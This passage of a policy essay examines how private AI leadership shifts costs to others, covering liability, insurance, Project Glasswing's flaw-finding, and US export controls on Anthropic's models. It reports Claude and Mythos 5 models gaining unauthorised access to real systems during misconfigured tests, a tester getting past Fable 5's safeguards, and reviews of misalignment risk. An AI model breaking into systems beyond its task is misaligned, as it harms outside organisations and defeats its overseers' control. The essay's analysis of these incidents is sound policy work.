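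OpenAI is right that it is not alone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in tests built by one outside partner. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the real internet.

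If the externality argument is right, rival companies should have similar failures, since they all face the same incentives. But similar failures would also be likely if the whole industry were still learning to contain a new technology. A wrongly configured test would probably have cost little to prevent, so the price of safeguards can't be the whole explanation, though incentives may still have affected how much the companies spent on checking.

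### METR's review of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. It raised its rating of misalignment risk, the risk that models pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to low, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a personal blog. Anthropic also admitted that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

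In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

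It is worrying that the models' limited abilities are a source of safety, because Anthropic is working to remove those limits. As the models improve, security will depend more on safeguards, and competition makes it harder to wait for them. In November an outside group found that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down (ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026)). Even a chief executive who wants a slower pace may be unwilling to slow down unless competitors do too.

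The review is weaker evidence about why the safeguards fall short. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They did not investigate whether Anthropic had limited its safeguards to save money or keep up with rivals. The safeguards may instead fall short because nobody yet knows how to rule out misalignment, however much a company spends.

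The review also counts in Anthropic's favour, because the company had the right to block publication or redact the text and did neither. But readers cannot know how many critical reviews other companies have blocked.

### Do markets reward safety anyway?

Defenders of private leadership can reply that the worked example understates what a firm would lose in an accident. A real company would lose customers and staff as well as having to pay compensation. If the lost business came to $4 billion, the firm's total loss would be $5 billion, half of the damage, and it would break even on the safeguard. Losing $4 billion in business is plausible for a company the size of Anthropic, which investors valued at $1.5 trillion in November 2026, because it is less than 0.3% of the company's value.

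Companies have sometimes acted as this reply predicts. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after this year's incidents. Anthropic also held Mythos back from general release in April, giving up sales.

Reputation is a weaker safeguard when the public cannot tell what happened or which company was to blame. It also fails for the largest disasters. A catastrophe that did $10 trillion of damage could wipe out a company worth $1.5 trillion, but the company would bear only 15% of the loss. Market incentives therefore give the least protection against the largest accidents, which matter most for national security.

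Investors have not obviously filled the gap. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, campaigners led by the Center for AI Safety released a statement criticising the risks the company was taking. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed it. Anthropic still raised over $81 billion, the largest share offering ever, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Investors may have thought the warning was wrong, or they may have believed it and bought anyway, because shareholders can lose only what they invested, however much damage the company does to others.

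A better reply is that states have accidents too. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. It deliberately left the internet connection on, as was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic had built the model, but the institute, which had no product to sell, chose the test conditions.

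The institute published its own account of the incident, but other states have been far more secretive. When a tank of nuclear waste exploded at the Soviet Union's Mayak plutonium plant in 1957, the government evacuated thousands of people but did not publicly acknowledge the accident for about three decades. Officials who run a dangerous programme rarely pay for the damage themselves, so they create externalities too, and they can classify the evidence.

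### Would liability and insurance help?

Gertz and Kilcrease propose using liability, insurance, disclosure and procurement standards to make companies take account of the harm they might do to others. They prefer these to detailed technical rules, which they expect to become outdated as the technology changes.

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, changes the worked example most directly. If the law made the firm pay for all the damage, the safeguard would save it $100 million a year, and the firm would buy it. But injured people first have to win in court. Suppose the firm always bears its original 10% and a court might make it pay the other 90% as well. The firm will then buy the safeguard only if the chance of that ruling is above about 44%. That chance is hard to estimate today because American law gives little guidance on how to divide the blame between the developer of a model,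 the company that builds a product on it, and the user. Gertz and Kilcrease want Congress to settle this in advance. They also want government and industry to agree on good safety practice, so that courts have a standard for judging companies.

Liability also works only up to the amount a company can pay. A start-up with $3 billion in assets can lose at most $3 billion from a $10 billion accident, so the safeguard is worth at most $30 million to it, however strict the law is. Some security losses also have no obvious plaintiff. If a rival state stole a model and used it to improve its missiles, the whole country would be less safe, but few individuals could prove that they had lost money.

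California's lawsuit takes a different approach. A court order could require the safeguard, whatever share of the damage the firm bears. Making a company give up its profits may be less effective. If the firm in the example had to hand back a year's saving of $50 million only after an accident, the penalty would cost it an average of $1 million a year. The profits it stood to lose would have to be much larger than the saving to change its decision.

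Insurance lets a firm pay for the risk of a rare disaster through a yearly premium. If the firm were liable for the full $10 billion, a fair premium would be $200 million a year without the safeguard and $100 million with it, leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit. The firm would spend $50 million on the safeguard to save $100 million. If it were liable for only 10%, the safeguard would cut its premium by just $10 million, the same amount it saved without insurance, so insurance cannot replace liability.

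Insurance could even make things worse. An insurer that cannot tell whether a firm has installed a safeguard has to charge the same premium either way, so the firm saves nothing by installing it. Insurers find AI hard to judge, and some large ones have begun excluding it from their general policies. Gertz and Kilcrease suggest that independent bodies could certify AI products, which would give insurers a basis for charging careful companies less. Compulsory insurance would also help with start-ups that cannot pay for the damage they cause, because they would have to find an insurer willing to cover it before they could operate.

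### What disclosure and procurement can add

Disclosure does not change who pays for an accident, so it works only if someone acts on the information. In the worked example, the firm already gains $10 million from the safeguard. It would buy the safeguard if customers worried by the disclosure would otherwise reduce its profit by more than $40 million a year. Business customers might react that strongly, but consumers probably would not.

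Insurers also need information they can use to estimate risk. Cotra argues that AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that outsiders can prove or disprove, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A company could publish hundreds of pages and an insurer still might not be able to tell a 2% risk from a 1% risk.

Gertz and Kilcrease would require companies to report the most serious problems confidentially to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing office. This requirement would cover models that companies use only internally. Confidential reports would largely answer Anthropic's objection that openness helps its competitors. Officials would still need the power to act on the reports, for example by requiring a safeguard or testing a model before its release.

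In September 2026 Amodei offered a private alternative in which Anthropic would give outside evaluators such as METR lasting, employee-like access to its work, so they could check its practices and report incidents. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. Gyges is too dismissive of METR, which has criticised Anthropic in public, but is right that Anthropic could withdraw its authority, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor.

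Outside scrutiny can still do some good without legal force. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its models' work for incidents and found three break-ins. It discovered that it had missed some records, which contained a fourth break-in, only when it was gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator.

Officials could set procurement standards and refuse to buy from any developer that lacked the safeguard. The firm in the example would comply if government business earned it more than $40 million a year in profit. The Pentagon's initial commitment to OpenAI in 2025 was far too small to produce that much profit. Larger programmes may give the Pentagon more influence, and cautious businesses could copy its standards.

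However, a developer might install the safeguard only in the version it sells to the government. To prevent this, the contract would have to cover how the company trains and tests all its models. Even then, the requirement would not apply to a company that sells nothing to the government, such as a trading firm that uses its own model.

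## Who pays for a society's resilience to AI harms?

Liability, insurance and procurement standards can give AI companies better reasons to prevent accidents. Some accidents and attacks will happen anyway, and the harm they do depends on how well hospitals, utilities, banks and local governments cope. Most of these organisations do not build AI, and many have little money to spare for the problems it causes.

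Much of a society's resilience is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they pay, and one person's benefit does not reduce anyone else's. If the hospitals in a region keep malicious software out of the systems they share, every patient is safer, including patients of a hospital that spent nothing. Each hospital therefore has a reason to leave the spending to the others. A backup generator, by contrast, mainly protects the hospital that owns it, so hospitals buy generators without much prompting.

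### Best shot and weakest link

Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that some public goods depend only on the largest contribution (the best-shot rule) and others only on the smallest (the weakest-link rule). Finding a software flaw follows the best-shot rule, because one team that finds it can warn everyone. Installing the patch follows the weakest-link rule wherever an attacker can use one unpatched machine to reach all the others.

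Suppose ten electricity utilities share a network. Nine install a patch in five days, and the tenth takes 90. The average is only 13.5 days, but an attacker can get into the network through the tenth utility for 90 days. If the nine fast utilities cut their time to one day, the average falls to 9.9 days, but the network is still open for 90. If the tenth utility instead cuts its time to 20 days, the network is open for 20.

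The tenth utility may still be acting in its own interest. Suppose faster patching would cost it $300,000 a year and save it $100,000 in expected losses, while saving the other nine utilities and their customers $1 million. It will not spend the money, because it would lose $200,000 a year. The other nine could cover that loss for about $22,000 each and come out well ahead, but each would do better if the other eight paid instead.

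Hirshleifer's conclusion seems to contradict this pessimism. He found that free riding tends to do less damage under the weakest-link rule than in the standard case, and more under the best-shot rule. Nobody can leave a weakest-link job to others, because the whole group suffers if anyone neglects it, but under the best-shot rule everyone can wait for someone else to make the largest contribution.

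Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, shows when that conclusion holds. Each member of a group gains v if the shared system works and pays c for each unit of effort. The chance that the system works, P(x), depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, x. A member stops adding effort when:

v × P′(x) = c

Each member of a network stops adding effort when one more unit would cost as much as it gains. If the members are identical, they stop at the best level for the group. If they differ, the member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost stops first, and the others gain nothing by going further. A larger network is more likely to include a member with a very low ratio, so it tends to be less reliable.

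The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of which serve fewer than 10,000 people, and some have no full-time computer specialist. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the order in court, as did two water-industry associations, partly because of the cost, and the agency withdrew it.

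When private companies lead in AI, they supply flaw-finding well because it comes with a product they already want to sell. A model that can write complex software can also find mistakes in it, so Anthropic did not need a separate reason to build a flaw-finder. Companies supply best-shot goods less well when those goods have no market. A vaccine against a pathogen that nobody has made yet would protect everyone, but it has no customers unless a government orders it.

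Slow patching has already done serious harm. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows, but many hospitals had not installed it when the WannaCry attack used that flaw almost two months later. The attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, which cancelled thousands of appointments. The attackers relied on a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, so a state had created the danger and a private company had supplied the repair.

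Few real systems follow the weakest-link rule completely. If the ten utilities kept their networks separate, an attack on the slowest would cut off one town without affecting the other nine. Separation costs money too, but it limits how much the others depend on the least careful member.

### Who received Mythos first

When Anthropic decided in April 2026 to withhold its Mythos model, it also decided whom to protect first. The company said neither it nor any other developer had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model. It offered defenders early access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

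Anthropic chose the members. According to its *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners were three big cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business), four hardware makers (Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom), the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access to the model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to groups that work on the security of open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse.

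Choosing large software companies was reasonable, because a fix to Windows or to Amazon's cloud can protect millions of customers. But all eleven launch partners are American, and none runs a hospital or a water system. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have also agreed to invest in Anthropic.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the first group had not represented power, water and healthcare well. The company worked with the US government before the expansion, but set the entry requirements itself. It looked for organisations whose software was so widely used that a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A small-town utility would not qualify, though it might use software from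 a company that did. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need such tools.

A public authority might have chosen differently, perhaps by giving more weight to hospitals or allied governments. But it would have had to know that the model existed and build its own list.

### What happened to the flaws

By 22 May the partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's update on the programme, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

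Outsiders cannot see most of this work. As KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products quietly, so only the open-source part of the programme is open to measurement. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source flaws that Mythos and its other models have found:

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
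| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. The share of dangerous flaws still open is uncertain, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check and may include false alarms. Anthropic had also not yet reported many of the flaws that outside firms had confirmed, partly because it lacked the capacity.

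*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which is fewer than Anthropic reports. Only 15 of those have been marked as fixed since September, while Anthropic has added nearly 12,000 findings in the same period. VulnCheck and Anthropic probably define a fix differently, since maintainers sometimes release one without announcing it. Even by Anthropic's higher figure, far fewer findings have been fixed than discovered.

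Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and every report takes them time to check. Several told Anthropic that they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not describe vulnerabilities. Anthropic funds the search, but the maintainers have to deal with the false alarms, so the programme creates a small externality of its own.

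Companies can take over some of this burden. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports before sending them privately to six open-source projects. Maintainers need this kind of help, but six projects is a small number when Anthropic's reports alone cover 680. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that other companies have formed coalitions to secure open-source software. These companies have a commercial reason to help because their own products contain that software.

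The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest otherwise, since Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. Schneier's complaint that Anthropic asked the public to trust figures that outsiders could not check is stronger. Anthropic's ledger now contains a coded fingerprint of each finding that the company has reported or plans to report. Outsiders can use the fingerprints to confirm later that the company did not alter the details, but not to judge today how serious the unpatched flaws are.

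A patch also protects nobody until users install it. Anthropic's figure of 629 is the number of patches that maintainers have released, and there is no public count of how many hospitals or utilities have installed them.

### The cost of changing encryption

A similar division of labour appeared in cryptography at the end of 2026. Today's most common methods for setting up secure connections would fail against a large enough quantum computer, so governments have asked organisations to switch to new ones. The main replacements rely on certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) being hard to solve.

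On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography by an internal Claude model. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems. The algorithm's running time grows much more slowly with the problem's size than cryptographers had thought possible, though still faster than any fixed power of that size.

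Public bodies responded within days. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, had found that the algorithm does not break the two main American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to continue the switch.

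According to the cybersecurity news site The Record, US officials urged a faster switch that same week because of separate, unpublished discoveries about the encryption now in use, but they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Organisations therefore have to abandon that encryption sooner, even though a new attack has raised questions about its replacements.

Organizations that use the old encryption will pay to replace it, and taxpayers will cover government systems. Banks have to find every system that uses it, and manufacturers have to update or replace devices. In 2024 the White House estimated that the federal government would spend about $7.1 billion on the switch between 2025 and 2035, not counting national security systems. If a later attack broke one of the new lattice-based standards, some of the work would have to be redone.

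It would be unfair to make Anthropic pay for the response. The mathematical weakness existed before Claude found it, and a public warning is far better than a secret discovery by a hostile state. But as with Mythos, one company with a powerful model can find a weakness, and then every organisation that relies on the affected systems has to act.

Public bodies also supplied some of the most valuable work. NIST began an open competition for the new standards in 2016 and drew on cryptographers from around the world. In 2025 it chose a backup for ML-KEM based on different mathematics. The backup could save years if the lattice methods behind ML-KEM fail, but no single company had much reason to pay for a standard that the world might never need.

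### What is left after the accidents

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that countries should judge AI by its net benefit, meaning its benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and wider disruption. A country that adopts AI first may therefore fall behind one that adopts it later but copes better with these harms. Jackson expects some accidents to be unavoidable because AI agents act quickly inside systems that are already complex and tightly connected.

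In Jackson's illustration, the runner-up eventually overtakes the leader because AI does it just 5% less damage. AI brings each country $100 billion a year in benefits. The leader starts two years earlier but suffers $90 billion a year in damage, so its net gain is $10 billion a year. The runner-up suffers $85.5 billion a year in damage and gains $14.5 billion, so it catches up about six and a half years after the leader began. If the leader's damage were $102 billion a year, it would lose $2 billion a year, while the runner-up, still with 5% less damage, would gain $3.1 billion.

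The result depends heavily on damage being almost as large as the benefits. If the leader's damage were only $10 billion a year, the same 5% advantage would be worth $500 million a year, and the runner-up would need more than 360 years to catch up. Jackson accepts that incidents so far have had modest costs, which have fallen mostly on the organisations that caused them. The argument is strongest as a case for insurance against accidents becoming much larger or spreading more easily.

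Jackson also does not address how benefits and losses fall on different groups within a country. This distribution matters a great deal under private leadership because many of the losses that reduce the country's net benefit never appear in an AI company's accounts.

Jackson recommends that companies limit how many orders an AI agent may place in an hour, that utilities keep manual controls in working order, and that data centres build ways to isolate one customer's misbehaving AI without shutting down everyone else's. These precautions cost money every year and may show no return until something goes wrong. Jackson warns that firms may also hold back because another firm's carelessness could undo their work, as researchers on infrastructure protection feared after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

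### What governments can do, and what they spend

Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a CNAS paper from November 2025, call AI risk "a public problem in private hands". The government has the duty to protect the country, while companies have most of the technical knowledge. They want the US government to build three capacities:

- Situational awareness, the ability to detect new AI capabilities and risks and understand what they mean for security. This would require more money for the government's AI testing centre and better protection for whistleblowers.
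- Policy agility, the ability to change rules quickly. Officials would prepare plans in advance for particular dangers, because an ordinary federal rule can take two or three years.
- Incident response, the ability to contain an accident or attack and learn from it. Agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators would rehearse together, and a review board with the power to demand evidence would investigate serious incidents.

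Such capacities decay easily, as the American record on cyberattacks shows. The government published a national plan for responding to cyber incidents in 2016 and did not substantially revise it for eight years. Its Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major breaches, finished only three investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. The board could not compel companies to give evidence, and some became reluctant to cooperate with its last inquiry.

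These capacities would help officials in Washington more directly than they would help the tenth utility. The US cybersecurity agency CISA can order civilian federal agencies to act at once, and in 2024 it made them disconnect a vulnerable product within two days. It can only encourage a private hospital or a city water department to act that quickly. Even if CISA could order them to, many would need money and staff to comply.

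In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience "the most neglected component today" among defences against AI risks. They made the claim while launching a research organisation that will work on resilience, and did not back it there with a comparison of spending. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* also favours resilience over restricting which models companies may release, and notes that governments have been reluctant to invest in it.

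The claim is hard to test because resilience has no budget line of its own. A hospital's backups and a utility's spare engineer appear in ordinary operating costs. The available figures are small. In 2021 Congress created a $1 billion, four-year programme to improve cybersecurity in state and local government. Divided among roughly 90,000 local governments, that is less than $3,000 each per year. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend about $2 billion a day on capital projects in 2026, twice the programme's entire budget. Data centres are expensive and the two sums buy very different things, but it is hard to conclude from them that spending on resilience has kept pace.

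### Do defenders get the tools too?

Supporters of rapid private progress reasonably reply that defenders can use the new models too. An AI that finds flaws can also write patches, watch a network for intruders and check new software before its release. On this view, slowing the companies down would delay the best available defence.

The evidence supports this argument where organisations control their own software. Anthropic reported in May that customers of its Claude Security product had used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They patched faster than open-source projects largely because they were fixing their own code. They also kept most of the benefit, so they had good reason to pay for the work.

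For everyone else, the argument holds if defenders can repair a flaw and install the patch before attackers get a comparable model. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. The total is 19 days if installation takes five days, and 104 if it takes ninety. Open-weight models lag by four months, so even the slowest utility in the example could have finished with two weeks to spare.

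That calculation is too optimistic. The two-week average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, and they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then. If the four-month lag also applied to hacking, open-weight models would have caught up with Mythos around August, yet most of the reported flaws were still unpatched in November.

Releasing a patch can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such public clues into working attacks. Suppose attackers once needed ten days to do this. The nine utilities that patch in five days would have been safe, and the tenth would have been vulnerable for 80 days. If AI cuts the ten days to two, the nine become vulnerable for three days each and the tenth for 88. A head start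 in finding the flaw does not shorten these periods of vulnerability.

AI companies and cloud providers could help by doing the patching themselves. Firefox updates itself on most computers, so Mozilla's 271 repairs did not depend on millions of people remembering to install them. A small utility that rents its software from a cloud company can rely on that company's engineers to patch it. This reduces the risk that the utility falls behind on patches, but exposes it to its supplier's failures. A faulty automatic update can spread as fast as a good one, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024.

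Some equipment cannot update itself. A water pump's controller may be twenty years old, and a hospital may have to take a scanner out of service and retest it after any change. A better AI model can write the patch for such a machine in minutes, but the owner still pays a technician to install it and goes without the machine in the meantime.

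## Can a government control AI firms it does not own, and what does that cost its allies?

In April 2026 Anthropic decided for itself who could use Mythos. In June the US government, which does not own the company, used an existing export-control law to take over that decision for the model's successor. Its order cut off customers in allied countries along with everyone else.

### What the law lets a government demand

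The US government has several ways to influence private AI firms, but only some of them have legal force.

| Lever | Legal basis | What it can make a firm do |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Get a licence before supplying controlled technology to foreigners |
| Emergency production powers | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Put government orders first and hand over business information |
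| Access to chips | The same two acts | Obey limits on chip exports and, in a shortage, accept rationing |
| Access to land and energy | Federal land, environmental and power laws | Meet conditions in return for a site or a permit |
| Testing agreements | The agreement itself | Only what the firm has agreed to |
| Informal pressure | None | Nothing, though the firm may fear the other levers |

Export controls are the government's fastest way to control AI firms it does not own. The Commerce Department can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once and without public consultation. The department has already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The rules also cover "deemed exports" inside the United States, so if an engineer in California gives controlled source code to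 a Chinese colleague there, the law treats that as an export to China.

The Defense Production Act lets the president make a company accept a defence contract and fill it before its other orders. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February. The act probably could not have forced Anthropic to supply a version of Claude without its two limits, because the Commerce Department's rules allow a firm to turn down an order for something it does not supply. The act is more useful for collecting information. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report the results of safety tests on their most powerful models, but Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office.

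Chips give Washington more influence over foreign buyers than over American AI companies. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could import. In countries not under an arms embargo, the rule also allowed only companies headquartered in the top tier to store the parameters of the most powerful closed models, and only in data centres that met strict security standards, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

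Energy gives the government less leverage over AI companies. Biden offered them federal land for data centres if they met certain conditions, including security requirements, and Trump revoked that offer too. A company that dislikes such conditions can build on private land, where it deals mostly with state regulators and the local utility.

### Testing by consent

The government's main AI testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to let it test their models for national security risks before release, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. CAISI cannot demand a model from a company that refuses, and it cannot delay a release. It is also small. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor,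 the AI Safety Institute, about one seven-hundredth of what the hardware in xAI's Colossus cost.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that expanded this voluntary system and put the security agencies in the lead. An earlier version would have given the government 90 days with each new model. According to Lawfare, the White House cancelled that version's signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders called to object. The version Trump signed twelve days later reduced the period to 30 days.

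Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the security agencies devise a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme. Developers of covered models may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release them to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days therefore end when the first partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does.

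The order expressly does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and it provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. CSIS doubted that the order would change much, because most big developers were already sharing their models.

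### The order of 12 June

Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (the version of Mythos 5 for the general public). The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so by midnight it had switched off both models for everyone.

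The two sides disagree about the reason. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made a cyberweapon usable, and Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor software flaws, all of which the government already knew about and other public models could find. Outsiders don't have enough evidence to settle this. Rozenshtein notes that the order looked selective because the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities and was already fighting Anthropic in court.

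The legal basis is shaky. People who use Fable 5 receive its answers but not the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that under the department's past guidance, potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

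Rozenshtein found the legal theory plausible, because a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. But he wrote this the day before Bloomberg published the letter, which restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

Fortune (2026) reported that the department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" on 26 June. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access to Fable 5 began to return the next day.

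The episode showed how much easier it is to control a closed model than an open one. Anthropic switched off its own models within hours. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is something physical to track. That is a good objection to controls on published parameters, which anyone can copy, but not to controls on models that a company can shut down itself.

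### Is this a licensing system?

On 26 June, without waiting for a letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested the limited release, but that government vetting of who gets a new model should not be "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

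Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, although no single step does. The government now sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it first and decides when the public may have it. The Center is a progressive think tank that opposes Trump on most issues, but Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, reached much the same conclusion. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he calls the voluntary scheme de facto involuntary.

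OpenAI, however, had no legal duty to comply. According to an analysis on the legal site Just Security, courts would quickly block a compulsory scheme unless Congress had authorised it. OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone and waited to see what happened. But it had just seen a competitor lose its two best products for refusing a request, and a lawsuit takes far longer than a company can delay a product launch.

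"De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened in June and July. In one respect the arrangement is harder on companies than real licensing. A licensing law normally sets out the standard applicants must meet and how they can appeal a refusal, whereas a company that agrees to an informal request has no decision to appeal. Officials can also treat competitors differently without explaining why. This matters for security as well as fairness, because a developer that fears favouritism has a reason to focus on pleasing officials instead of fixing the model.

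The system has been much harder to judge since August, because the government has kept its rules secret. In October, the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed several unknowns, including which models the framework covers, who has been able to read it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models.

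The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September, as Allen (2026) describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. It later narrowed its request to a few categories, including the framework's text, its legal authority and the list of trusted partners. On 30 October the White House cyber office refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

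Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense because a developer who knew them could train a model to do well or badly on them. That reason does not apply to the scheme's legal authority, and it is hard to see how publishing that would help an attacker.

### What foreign customers lost

The June order targeted an American company but also affected foreign customers who had no say in it. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), by two technology specialists at the University of Surrey, describes how businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to the models without warning. Some firms had built the models into their daily operations and had to stop in the middle of a task.

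Suppose a hospital in Leeds used Fable 5 to sort letters from family doctors, and had bought it through two cloud companies in case one failed. It would have lost both services at once, because the duty to comply fell on Anthropic, whichever cloud delivered the model. It would probably have had no claim for compensation, since Anthropic was obeying the law. Cloud contracts commonly promise that a service will work 99.9% of the time, which allows for about nine hours of failure a year. This interruption lasted about 18 days, nearly fifty times as long.

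The harm was also limited because the letter named only two models, so the hospital could have gone back to an older Claude or bought a competitor's product. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that they are generalising from a single case, and that most successful cyberattacks still exploit basic mistakes such as unpatched software. A hospital with poor passwords is in more danger from them than from losing access to a frontier model.

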